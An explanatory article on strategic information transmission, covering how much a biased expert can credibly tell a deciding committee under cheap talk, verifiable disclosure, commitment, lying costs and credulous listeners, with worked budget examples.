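# What a biased expert can credibly tell a deciding committee

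## The advice problem and its basic terms

People who make decisions often depend on someone else for the facts, and that person often has a stake in the outcome. Investors listen to analysts whose firms do business with the companies under review. Legislatures listen to members who specialise in a subject and may want a different law from the rest of the chamber. Economists and political scientists use the theory of strategic information transmission, a branch of game theory, to work out how much such an expert can credibly tell a listener who knows about the stake.

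A committee has to set a budget between 0 and 1. One figure is right for the job, and the committee initially considers every figure in that range equally likely to be right. An expert knows the right figure but always wants 0.1 more, perhaps because the money goes to the expert's own department. The committee knows about this bias.

### Why a plain claim fails

Suppose the right figure is 0.40, so the expert wants the committee to choose 0.50. If the committee believes whatever it hears, the expert reports 0.50 and gets it. The committee expects this, so it takes 0.1 off every report. The expert then reports 0.60, and the committee again chooses 0.50. If the committee takes off 0.2, the expert reports 0.70. Whatever the discount, the expert adds that much plus another 0.1 to the right figure, so the committee's choice is always 0.1 too high.

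The expert can exaggerate only so far, because no budget exceeds 1. With no discount, an expert reports 1 whenever the right figure is 0.9 or more. With a discount of 0.1 this happens from 0.8 upwards, and with a discount of 0.2 from 0.7 upwards. The committee cannot distinguish between the cases in which the expert reports 1, so each round of discounting loses some of the information it hoped to recover.

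Reporting honestly does not solve the expert's problem either. Once listeners expect inflated reports, they infer too low a value from a truthful one, as Kartik (2008) describes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. If an expert truthfully reports 0.40 and the committee subtracts 0.1 for expected inflation, it acts on 0.30, which is worse for both of them than acting on 0.40.

A cleverer choice of words would not help. If any code let the committee work out the right figure exactly, an expert who knew the figure was 0.40 but wanted the committee to set 0.50 would send the message for 0.50. The committee would then set 0.50, and the code would no longer mean what the committee took it to mean.

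This argument depends on the expert being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) give an example with four possible figures: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The expert wants the committee to choose 3/16 more than the right figure. If the right figure is 0, an honest report leaves the expert 3/16 away from the ideal, while a claim of 1/4 leaves a gap of only 1/16, so the expert lies. If the expert instead wants only 0.1 more, with the same four figures, honesty leaves a gap of 0.1 and the smallest possible lie overshoots by 0.15, so the expert tells the truth. If the possible figures are close enough together, the expert lies again. Coarse statements can still be credible when precise ones are not. In the continuous case, the expert can credibly reveal only which interval contains the figure.

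### State, action, bias and loss

The right figure is the *state*, the fact that determines which decision is best. The budget the committee sets is the *action*. The *bias*, written b, is the distance between the action the expert wants and the action the decision-maker wants in a given state; here it is 0.1.

For both sides, the loss from a miss grows faster than the size of the miss. The usual way to model this is *squared-error loss*. If the state is θ and the action is a, the committee loses (a − θ)² and the expert loses (a − θ − 0.1)². A miss of 0.2 therefore causes four times as much loss as a miss of 0.1.

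Under squared-error loss, the best action is the average of the states the committee still considers possible, weighted by their probability. With no information, the best action is 0.5 and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. If an auditor with no stake in the matter establishes that the state lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the committee chooses 0.6 and its average loss falls to 0.0133.

Moving from the wide range to the narrow one is an example of *Bayesian updating*, which means revising the probability of each state according to how likely the evidence would be if that state were true. When the evidence is a message from an expert who has a stake in the decision, the committee must ask in which states that expert would have chosen to send it. For example, if an expert always adds 0.2, a report of 0.60 is evidence for 0.40.

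A committee that updates correctly sometimes sets the budget too high and sometimes too low, but it is right on average. The expert's bias therefore doesn't raise the average budget, which stays at 0.5 over all states whatever the expert says. Wolitzky shows that the expert's average loss equals the committee's average loss plus b², which here adds 0.01. So before the expert learns the figure, the two agree that more information is better. They disagree only once the expert knows the figure and would like to misstate it.

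### Equilibrium and babbling

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) set out three conditions for an equilibrium in games of advice in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, their study of legislatures. The listener takes the best action given its beliefs, the expert sends the best message given how the listener will respond, and the listener's beliefs fit what the expert actually does. The third condition is included because one would not expect a listener to keep misreading the expert in the same way forever. The naive committee above fails this condition because it believes reports of 0.50 from an expert who knows the figure is 0.40.

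There is always an equilibrium in which the expert's messages are unrelated to the state and the committee ignores them and sets 0.5. The committee can learn nothing from the messages, and the expert can gain nothing by changing them. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and its loss in the budget example is the full 0.0833. An equilibrium in which the messages carry information is *informative*.

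How much the two sides can improve on babbling depends on how closely their interests align. Full honesty is an equilibrium when expert and listener want the same thing, but every equilibrium is as bad as babbling when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The economist Thomas Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, and Wolitzky traces the modern theory to the question of what happens between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982) answered it in *Strategic Information Transmission* for one expert, one listener and a state that is a single number. They found that communication is always partial when interests differ, and that the best equilibrium becomes more informative as interests move closer together.

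### Cheap talk, evidence and commitment

Crawford and Sobel's model is one of *cheap talk*, meaning that sending a message does not directly affect the expert's payoff, nobody can check the message, and it binds neither side. The expert may say anything in any state, and the committee then does whatever seems best. The results depend heavily on these conditions. Frechette (2017), in slides on a laboratory study of communication, sorts the main models by whether the sender's information is verifiable and whether the sender can commit, neither of which is true in cheap talk.

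*Verifiable disclosure* covers evidence that the expert can withhold but cannot fake. Suppose the expert in the budget example holds a certificate stating the right figure, and the committee knows this. The expert can show the certificate or stay silent. If the committee responds to silence by setting 0.5, an expert whose figure is above 0.5 will show the certificate to get more. An expert whose figure is below 0.3 will also show it, because 0.5 is too much even for someone who wants 0.1 extra. Only experts with figures between 0.3 and 0.5 stay silent. Those figures average 0.4, so the committee should respond to silence with 0.4. But then only experts with figures between 0.2 and 0.4 stay silent, and the best response drops to 0.3. The same reasoning lowers the response to 0, at which point an expert can no longer hide a higher figure by staying silent. The committee therefore learns the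 right figure, even though the same bias rules out full honesty in cheap talk.

Real listeners do not always follow the chain of reasoning to its end. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple disclosure game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

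In *persuasion with commitment*, the sender chooses a reporting rule before learning the facts and must then follow it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially believes the chance of guilt is 30 percent. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must by law report the full outcome.

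The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant then has an even chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 defendants, despite knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions. An investigation that always revealed the truth would have led to 30 convictions.

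The prosecutor's influence depends on the duty to report the actual result. A prosecutor who could announce any result would always announce an incriminating one, so the judge would learn nothing and, with a 30 percent chance of guilt, would acquit everyone. Committing to report the actual result raises convictions from zero to 60 in 100 cases.

But commitment can also help the listener. The budget expert's average loss is the committee's plus 0.01, so an expert who could commit in advance would choose to reveal everything. This would reduce the committee's loss from its level under cheap talk to zero. Without a binding rule, the committee can't rely on a promise to reveal everything, because the expert will want to break it once they know the figure.

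Kartik treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a scale and places most real communication between them. Lying carries no penalty in cheap talk, while under verifiable disclosure the penalty is too large for anyone to attempt it.

### Two kinds of committee

In this literature, "committee" can mean either the group that receives advice and decides or the group that gives the advice. Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, uses the word for any group that decides by voting. The budget committee is of this kind, since it listens and then decides. Students of the US Congress usually mean a small group of legislators who study a subject and report to the whole chamber. Such a committee knows the facts but does not make the final decision.

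A *deciding committee* is a group that hears the expert and decides, usually by vote. In a legislature, the *specialist committee* is the informed subgroup that acts as the expert, and the *floor* is the full legislature, which decides. Economists call the expert the "sender" and a single decision-maker the "receiver."

Gilligan and Krehbiel brought the advice problem into the study of legislatures. They wanted to explain why a majority of the US House of Representatives, which can set its own rules, often adopts rules that stop it from amending what its specialist committees propose. In their model, the outcome of a policy is the policy itself plus an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. The floor wants an outcome of 0 and the specialist committee wants a somewhat higher one, so the committee's preferred policy is higher than the floor's by the same fixed amount whatever the unknown quantity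 is. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual outcome and the one it wants. This is essentially the budget problem, with that fixed amount as the bias.

They add two things to it. First, the specialist committee must use resources to acquire its knowledge, and the floor can see whether it has done so but not what it has learned. Second, the floor chooses beforehand between an open rule, under which it may rewrite the committee's bill, and a closed rule, under which it must accept the bill or keep the status quo. In a 1989 sequel, Gilligan and Krehbiel let the floor hear from two informed committee members. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2018) later tested that setting in the laboratory.

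### When one member can stand for the whole

Gilligan and Krehbiel treat the floor, which has hundreds of members, as a single actor. The usual justification is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948.

Suppose a deciding committee has five members who, in a given state, want budgets of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Each member likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. The *median member* wants 0.4, since two members want less and two want more. In a vote between 0.4 and 0.5, 0.4 wins three to two, with the support of the members who want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It also beats 0.3 by three to two, with the support of the members who want 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. No budget beats 0.4 in a head-to-head vote. The median member's favourite is therefore enough to predict the committee's choice, and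 the bias that matters is the distance between that favourite and the expert's. An expert who wants 0.5 has a bias of 0.1 by this measure, even though one member also wants 0.5.

Black's theorem is about outcomes that voters can foresee, but the members vote without knowing the state, so each motion is a gamble over outcomes. The argument still holds under squared-error loss. A member's average loss from a gamble is the squared distance between its average outcome and the member's favourite, plus the variance of the outcome, which is the same for every member. The difference in loss between two gambles is therefore linear in the member's favourite outcome. It changes sign at most once, so the supporters of one gamble are all on one side of a dividing point, and the side that contains the median member has the majority. Banks and Duggan (2006), in *A Social Choice Lemma on Voting Over Lotteries*,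 prove a more general version that also holds in several dimensions, provided that some voter's favourite outcome is one that no majority would replace.

That proviso is demanding. If the committee must settle the budget and the deadline together, there may be no such voter, and the median argument fails. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) offer a partial substitute in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. Under certain conditions on how preferences are spread, no alternative can beat the mean voter's favourite if a change needs a 64 percent majority.

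The shortcut also assumes that all members hear the same advice and have no private knowledge. If the expert can privately tell different members different things, or if each member has separate evidence when voting, the median member's preferences are no longer enough to predict what the committee will learn or decide.

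## One biased expert and one decision-maker

When the median member's preferences settle every vote, the committee acts as a single decision-maker, and the advice problem has an exact solution. An expert who always wants 0.1 more than the right budget can credibly say only whether that budget is below or above 0.3. The committee sets 0.15 if the expert says below and 0.65 if the expert says above. Its average loss is 0.0308, compared with 0.0833 if it learns nothing.

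### Deriving the intervals

Between any two budgets the committee might set in equilibrium, the expert prefers the one closer to the expert's ideal, which is the right figure plus 0.1. Because this ideal rises with the state, the expert prefers the lower budget in low states and the higher one in high states, and is indifferent at a single state in between. The states that lead to each budget therefore form an unbroken range.

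There can't be many such ranges. The committee sets the lower budget only for states below the point of indifference, so that budget can't be above the point. The expert's favourite budget at that point is 0.1 above it, halfway between the two budgets. The lower budget is therefore at least 0.1 below halfway, and the two budgets are at least 0.2 apart. With a bias of b, the gap is at least 2b, so only a limited number of budgets fit between 0 and 1. Wolitzky proves a similar bound for a much wider class of preferences.

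The same indifference fixes the boundaries exactly. Suppose an interval of length L ends at some boundary and an interval of length U begins there. All states are equally likely, so the committee sets the midpoint of whichever interval the expert names. Seen from the boundary, the lower budget is L/2 down and the upper one is U/2 up. At the boundary the expert wants a budget b higher than the state, which is L/2 + b away from the lower budget and U/2 − b away from the upper one. If the upper budget were closer, the expert would prefer it in states just below the boundary too, and would name the upper interval there. So the distances must be equal:

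L/2 + b = U/2 − b, which gives U = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L₁, their lengths add up to N·L₁ + 2bN(N−1), and this sum must be 1. Hence

L₁ = (1 − 2bN(N−1)) / N.

The lowest interval must have positive length, so the maximum number of intervals is the largest N for which 2bN(N−1) is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for language models, gives this maximum as −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

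With b = 0.1, the expression 2bN(N−1) is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three. It must be below 1, so there can be at most two intervals. The lower one has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and the upper one has length 0.7. When the right figure is at the boundary, 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. An expert who knows that the right figure is 0.40 says it is above 0.3, and the committee sets 0.65.

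A less biased expert can say more. With b = 0.04, the expression is 0.96 for four intervals and 1.6 for five. From lowest to highest, the four intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, so the boundaries are at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. The committee sets 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 or 0.755.

In both cases the reports become vaguer in the direction of the bias. If an expert who wants a bigger budget says that a small one is needed, the committee can take that statement as fairly precise, because it goes against the expert's interest. A statement that the figure is high has to cover a wide range, or else the expert would also make it when a lower figure would do.

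### How much information survives

The state falls in an interval of length L with probability L, and the committee's average squared error within that interval is L²/12. The interval therefore contributes L³/12 to the average loss. Adding up the contributions of all N intervals gives

average loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The term 1/(12N²) is what the committee would lose if the N intervals were equal. The rest of the loss arises because they are unequal. With b = 0.1 and two intervals, the two parts are 0.0208 and 0.01, for a total loss of 0.0308. With b = 0.04 and four intervals, they are 0.0052 and 0.0080, for a total of 0.0132.

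| Bias | Most intervals possible | Lengths | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.0308 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |

For small biases the loss is close to b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves the loss. But even a bias of 0.01 gives the committee a typical error (the square root of its average loss) of 0.057, nearly six times the distance between what the two sides want.

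Informative talk ends when the bias reaches 0.25, because the lower of the two intervals has length (1 − 4b)/2, which falls to zero there. An expert who learns that the right budget is 0 should be the most willing to give a low report. With a bias of 0.25, this expert wants a budget of 0.25 and is indifferent between telling the truth, which leads to a budget of 0, and saying nothing useful, which leads to 0.5. With any larger bias, the expert prefers 0.5 even in this state, so no low report is credible.

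The arithmetic depends on the uniform state and the squared errors, but the interval structure holds more generally. Crawford and Sobel showed for a broad class of preferences that every equilibrium divides the states into intervals, and that equilibria exist with every number of intervals from one up to some maximum. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample to incorrect statements in the original proof and supplies a correct proof of the theorem.

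### What the expert loses

The vagueness hurts the expert too. With a bias of 0.1, the expert's average loss is 0.0408, and a binding commitment to honesty would cut it to 0.01.

The expert would be better off if the committee knew the truth, both on average and in 65 percent of individual cases. The two-interval equilibrium gives the expert a better budget only when the right figure is between 0 and 0.15 or between 0.45 and 0.65. When the right figure is 0.40, for example, the expert wants 0.50 and gets 0.65. A committee that knew the truth would set 0.40, which is closer to what the expert wants.

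### Which equilibrium to expect

The numbers so far apply to the equilibrium with the most intervals, but the two sides might reach a different one. With a bias of 0.04 there are four equilibria, with one, two, three and four intervals, and the committee's losses are 0.0833, 0.0224, 0.0135 and 0.0132 respectively. Each equilibrium sustains itself. For example, if the committee expects to hear only whether the figure is above or below 0.42, the boundary in the two-interval equilibrium, it will treat any finer statement as one of these two, so the expert has no reason to make one.

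The usual argument for the equilibrium with the most intervals is that both sides do better in it on average. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this compelling, because the expert already knows the state when speaking, and which equilibrium the expert prefers depends on that state. With a bias of 0.1, an expert who knows that the state is 0.40 wants the committee to choose 0.50, which is what it chooses if it hears nothing informative. This expert would prefer the babbling equilibrium to the one that is better for both sides on average.

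The standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what listeners may believe after an unexpected message. But the expert can send any message without penalty, so one can describe any of these equilibria so that the expert sends each available message some of the time, which leaves no unexpected messages.

Chen and colleagues propose a different test, *no incentive to separate* (NITS). An equilibrium passes if the expert in the lowest state, where the right figure is 0, likes its outcome at least as much as having the committee know the truth. With a bias of 0.1, this expert wants 0.1. Babbling fails because it leads to 0.5, which is 0.4 too high, while the truth would lead to 0, which is only 0.1 too low. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it leads to 0.15, which is only 0.05 too high.

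In the budget problem, the test always selects the equilibrium with the most intervals. The expert in state 0 wants a budget of b and gets L₁/2, which is at least as good for the expert as a budget of 0 when L₁ ≤ 4b. Substituting the formula for L₁ gives 2bN(N+1) ≥ 1, which holds exactly when N + 1 intervals do not fit.

This one state matters so much because the committee worries about exaggeration, so a claim that the figure is very low should be easy to believe. Suppose the bias is 0.1, the two sides are babbling, and the expert says, "The figure is below 0.2." If the committee believes this, it sets a budget of 0.1. The expert prefers 0.1 to the default budget of 0.5 exactly when the figure is below 0.2, so the expert wants to make the statement only when it is true. Once the committee understands this, it infers that the figure is above 0.2 whenever the expert doesn't make the statement,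 and it raises its default budget to 0.6. The expert then prefers to make the low statement in more states, so the boundary rises until it settles at 0.3, in the two-interval equilibrium.

One objection to this story comes from a standard the economist Joseph Farrell had proposed earlier, which rejects any equilibrium that such a self-confirming statement would upset. The two-interval equilibrium fails it too. An expert could say that the figure is above 0.633. If the committee believed this, it would set about 0.817, which the expert would prefer to 0.65 exactly when the figure really was above 0.633. In the uniform, squared-error case with several equilibria, no equilibrium meets Farrell's standard.

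Chen and colleagues therefore need a reason to trust low statements more than high ones. One possible reason is that the expert can prove that the figure is no higher than its true value, but not that it is no lower. Although the expert is tempted to overstate, the option to prove this removes every equilibrium that fails the test, because an expert in state 0 would rather use the proof than accept the outcome of such an equilibrium. It adds no new equilibria. Their example is a panel that deliberates behind closed doors and wants the public to think it took its time. The panel's announcement proves that it deliberated no longer than that, but the panel can't prove that it deliberated right up to the announcement. If the expert could instead prove that the figure is no lower than its true value, this would reveal everything, as the certificate does under verifiable disclosure.

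Their other reason is that talk is rarely quite costless. They add a small cost of lying, or a small chance that the expert is honest and the listener credulous, and let these shrink to zero. The equilibria that remain in the limit pass the test, provided that higher states never lead to lower messages. Without some such restriction, the argument from honest and credulous people fails, because any equilibrium can be the limit in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions.

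*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this restriction contributes. It begins with two people who want the same thing and have two words for two equally likely states. Even they can be in an equilibrium where the speaker picks at random between a code and its reverse, the listener does the same, and no information passes. Standard refinements do not rule out this equilibrium. If both people know that "high" never stands for something lower than "low", they cannot use the reversed code, and using the words in their ordinary sense is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better.

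In the budget problem, repeatedly removing strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another leaves only the equilibrium with the most intervals. The same equilibrium is the only one left when each side keeps adjusting to the other's last strategy. The expert's messages in this equilibrium are informative but inflated, because the expert uses only the highest ones available.

The case for the most informative equilibrium is thus fairly good if the two sides share a language in which bigger numbers mean bigger figures. In practice, the choice among equilibria often matters less than it seems, as long as the two sides don't babble. With a bias of 0.04, going from three intervals to four lowers the expected loss by only 0.0003. Chen and colleagues note that "most informative" is also slightly misleading, because the extra interval usually doesn't subdivide the old ones. With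 three intervals, the boundaries are at 0.173 and 0.507, and both shift when a fourth interval is added.

### Several issues at once

All this assumes the committee wants to know a single number. Suppose instead it must set budgets for two departments. The right figures are independent, each uniform on 0 to 1, and the expert wants each budget to be b above the right figure. The expert says only which department needs more. If the committee believes this, its best estimates are 2/3 for that department and 1/3 for the other.

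The committee will hand out one budget of 2/3 and one of 1/3 whatever the expert says, so the expert can't raise the total and controls only which department gets which. Under squared-error loss, the expert gains (2/3) × (θ₁ − θ₂) by naming the first department rather than the second, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the right figures for the two departments. The bias cancels out, so an expert with a bias of 0.3, or even 3, would rank the departments honestly, though the same expert could say nothing credible about either department alone. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative Cheap Talk*, explain that this happens because the two sides agree on the order of the actions they want even when they differ strongly on the size.

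Ranking two departments reduces the average loss per department from 0.0833 to 0.0556. Separate interval reports reduce it further when the bias is below about 0.186. With more departments, each one's position in the ranking gives a more precise estimate of its level. The loss per department from a complete ranking of n departments is 1/(6(n+1)), or 0.0152 for ten. At a bias of 0.1, a complete ranking beats separate reports when there are at least five departments.

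The equal biases matter here. Suppose the expert wants 0.3 too much for the first department and 0.1 too much for the second. The expert then wants the first department to have the bigger budget unless the second's need is greater by at least 0.2. If the committee took the ranking at face value, the expert would misreport it in 18 percent of cases. The committee can adjust for this bias, but Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin showed in 2007 that communication can break down if preferences or prior beliefs are too uneven across issues.

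In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh overcame the unevenness by making a strong assumption. They assumed that the expert ranks the listener's possible estimates the same way whatever the truth is, as a salesperson who only wants a sale might, and that the listener knows this ranking. In their opening example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are. The network wants viewers to think both are serious, and it cares four times as much about the first.

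Every combination of the two scandals can be plotted as a point in a square, with a line through the centre dividing the square in two. The network reports which side of the line the truth is on, and each possible report leads viewers to a pair of estimates, one for each scandal. The network may prefer the pair that one side produces. But rotating the line by half a circle swaps the two pairs, so the network's preference between the two sides reverses, and at some angle in between it must be indifferent. A report about the line at that angle is credible because the network gains nothing by lying.

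Suppose both scandals are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When the network plays up the first scandal, viewers' estimates are 0.56 and 0.26. When it plays up the second, they are 0.44 and 0.74. Four times the first estimate plus the second is 2.5 in both cases. Viewers barely react to news about the scandal the network is keen to push, but react strongly to news about the other. If the expert's preferences are linear in the estimates, as the network's are, the expert can reveal almost everything except along one dimension by answering further questions of the same sort. With two issues, that dimension is the weighted total the expert wants to raise.

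Such talk can also benefit the speaker. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a seller with two products of unknown quality and a buyer who will take at most one. The two qualities and the buyer's value from walking away are independent and uniform on 0 to 1. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 from each product and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the claim is believable because praising one product means running down the other. The buyer then expects the better product to have a quality of 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3.

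However, the network example is weak because the network is exactly indifferent between its two reports, so it has no positive reason to choose the true one. Wolitzky notes that if the network had a small private preference between the outcomes, its reports would presumably follow that preference and not the facts. He regards the robustness of these equilibria as an open question. Chakraborty and Harbaugh do prove several robustness results. For instance, if the expert might have any of a few different sets of preferences, informative talk survives as long as there are more issues than sets. Also, as the expert's preferences depend less on the facts, the gain from lying shrinks toward zero, though it may remain positive until that dependence is gone. The two-department ranking with equal biases is more robust because the expert strictly prefers the honest order.

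Rankings can also be distorted when the decision-maker can reject every option. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che, Dessein and Kartik, studies an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which project is best but is keener that some project should go ahead. If the adviser always recommended the best project, the decision-maker would expect more from some recommended projects than from others. When the outside option is moderately attractive, the decision-maker would then approve those projects and reject the rest. The adviser therefore has a reason to recommend a project that will be approved, even when another is better. The seller with two products avoids this problem because the products look alike beforehand, so the buyer would expect the same value from whichever one the seller recommended.

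### When the decision-maker has some information of her own

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a committee given only vague advice can end up worse off if it does some research itself, because the expert may respond by saying less.

In her simplest example, the state is 0, 1/2 or 1, each equally likely, and the expert wants an action 1/3 higher than the right one. A decision-maker with no information of her own can learn from the expert whether the state is 0. If the expert says it isn't, the decision-maker chooses 3/4. When the state is 0, the expert wants 1/3, which is closer to 0 than to 3/4, so the expert admits it. The decision-maker's average loss is 1/24, or 0.0417.

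Suppose the decision-maker also has a private signal that matches the state 70 percent of the time and is never wrong by more than one step. If the state is 0, the expert can lie and say that it is 1/2 or 1. With probability 0.7 her signal reads 0. She believes the report that the state isn't 0, and a state of 1 never produces this signal, so she concludes that the state is 1/2 and chooses 1/2. Otherwise her signal reads 1/2, and she chooses 0.65. Both choices are closer to the expert's preferred 1/3 than the 3/4 she would choose without a signal. The expert's average loss is now 0.0495 from lying and 0.1111 from telling the truth, so the expert will lie. She therefore can't believe the report, and it conveys no information. She has to rely on her signal alone, and her average loss rises to 6/85, or 0.0706.

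The decision-maker's signal makes exaggeration safer for the expert because it moves her action back towards the truth. Without the signal, an expert who overstated the case risked an action far higher than the expert wanted. She relies on her signal most when the expert's message is vague, so the wide upper interval becomes more attractive to the expert than the narrow lower one. Moreno de Barreda calls this the *information effect*. A *risk effect* works against it, because the expert no longer knows how the decision-maker will react. An expert with squared-error loss dislikes this uncertainty, which is greater after a vague message.

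To compare the two effects, she returns to a state that is uniform on 0 to 1, with a bias of 0.05 and a signal normally distributed around the truth. Without the signal, there are three intervals, with boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467, and the loss is 0.0159. A signal with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves the boundaries down to 0.086 and 0.39, which makes the intervals more uneven. If the decision-maker relied on the messages alone, the loss would now be 0.0213. The expert says less as the signal becomes more accurate. There are two intervals once the standard deviation falls below about 0.193, and no useful ones remain below about 0.09. The decision-maker gains overall only if the standard deviation is below 0.1735, and a less accurate signal leaves her worse off than having no signal.

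The decision-maker can't solve the problem by promising to ignore her own signal, because once she has it, using it is always in her interest. The result also requires the expert to know how good the signal is, though not what it shows. An expert who was unaware of the signal would go on reporting as before, and the decision-maker would benefit from both sources.

Looking does no harm in several cases. If the bias is at least 0.25, the expert wasn't telling her anything, so any signal is a gain. If her signal is accurate enough, she can do without the expert. The risk effect can also be the stronger one. Moreno de Barreda describes an expert with a bias of 0.25 whose loss rises with the sixth power of the error instead of the square. This expert tells an uninformed listener nothing useful, but reveals whether the state is below 0.0119 to a listener who has a signal with a standard deviation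 of 0.5. That is very little extra information, and it requires an extreme dislike of large errors.

The kind of signal also matters. Her analysis covers signals that are symmetric around the truth, but evidence that is most useful after a low report could instead encourage the expert to make one. She also considers only equilibria in which the expert reports intervals, although others can exist once the listener has private information. In a related model by Ernest Lai, the listener knows only whether the state is above or below some private cutoff. The expert again becomes less willing to share information, but the listener is always better off on average.

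## Lying costs, trusting listeners and what people do in the laboratory

The cheap-talk results assume that an expert can say anything without penalty and that the committee understands the expert's incentives perfectly. In practice, an adviser may face an audit, and some listeners may take a report at face value. Either possibility changes how much the expert reveals, and the trusting listeners can be systematically fooled.

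### A price on exaggeration

Kartik studies an expert who bears a cost for misreporting. An audit may expose a false report, falsifying accounts takes work, and many people dislike lying. In the budget problem, suppose an expert who reports m when the right figure is θ bears a cost of k(m − θ)², on top of the loss from the committee's decision. With k = 1, overstating the figure by 0.1 hurts the expert as much as a budget that is 0.1 away from the one the expert wants.

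When lying was free, the expert responded to any discount by overstating by that amount plus 0.1. The cost of lying stops this escalation. Suppose the committee discounts reports by just enough to arrive at the right figure. The budget is then b below what the expert wants, so raising the report slightly reduces the expert's loss from the decision at a rate of 2b. But it increases the cost of lying at a rate of 2k times the current overstatement. The expert stops raising the report when the two rates are equal, which happens at an overstatement of b/k, or 0.1 if k = 1.

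When the right figure is 0.40, the expert therefore reports about 0.50, and the committee correctly infers 0.40. The expert incurs a lying cost without deceiving anyone. Reporting 0.40 would still be worse for the expert, because the committee would discount it to about 0.30, raising the expert's loss from 0.020 to 0.039.

The overstatement is smaller near the bottom of the range. An expert whose figure is 0 reports 0, and the overstatement rises quickly towards b/k as the figure increases. An expert whose figure is θ makes the report r that solves e^(−kr/b) = 1 − (k/b)(r − θ).

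An expert whose figure is 0.95 would have to report about 1.05, but no budget can exceed 1, so all experts with figures above some cutoff report 1. With k = 1 the cutoff is 0.862, where the expert is indifferent between reporting 0.962, which reveals the figure, and reporting 1. When the committee hears 1, it sets the budget at 0.931. Below the cutoff, it can infer the figure exactly from the report, which was impossible in cheap talk.

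| Cost of lying (k) | Figures the committee can infer exactly | Committee's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.0308 |
| 0.25 | below 0.62 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | below 0.86 | 0.0002 |

A very small lying cost, k, may change only the wording of the report. If k is at most 0.0075, there is an equilibrium in which every expert reports 1 and uses a costless phrase to indicate whether the true figure is above or below 0.3. A larger cost also lets experts with a larger bias say something useful. Cheap talk becomes uninformative at a bias of 0.25, but with a lying cost the limit is k + 0.25.

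These results cover equilibria in which a higher figure never leads to a lower report and experts with different figures give the same report only at the top of the scale. Kartik uses a refinement to justify focusing on these equilibria but does not rule out others.

### When some listeners believe what they hear

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) considers an expert who addresses an audience, some of whom believe everything the expert says. Its main example is a financial analyst who cares about the market's average response.

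Suppose a quarter of investors are credulous and the analyst wants the average response to be 0.1 above the truth. The analyst overstates the truth by 0.4. Credulous investors respond 0.4 too high, while the others work out the truth and act on it, so the average response is 0.1 too high. The analyst has no reason to exaggerate further, because that would push the average past the target.

If a share α of listeners is credulous, the analyst overstates by b/α. Only the credulous are harmed, and each of them loses (b/α)². Each loses more when there are fewer of them, because the analyst must mislead each one by more to move the average. Their combined loss is proportional to b²/α, so it also rises as their share shrinks.

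The analyst does less well when facing one listener who may or may not be credulous. On a scale with no limit in either direction, one equilibrium has the same overstatement, b/α. If the listener is credulous with probability one quarter, a credulous listener overshoots the analyst's target by 0.3, and a sophisticated one falls short of it by 0.1. The analyst's average loss is 0.03, compared with 0.01 if the listener knew the truth.

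An expert's reports can fully reveal the state to sophisticated listeners only if the state has no upper limit, which is a reasonable approximation for a share price. If the scale stops at 1, the expert again gives the same report for different states near the top. Kartik shows that a probability q of facing a credulous listener has much the same effect as a lying cost of q/(1 − q).

Suppose a committee decides by vote, all its members want the right figure, and most of them are sophisticated. The sophisticated majority then determines the budget. The credulous minority has no effect on it, because voting does not average the members' responses. Exaggeration again carries no penalty for the expert, so the cheap-talk limits return.

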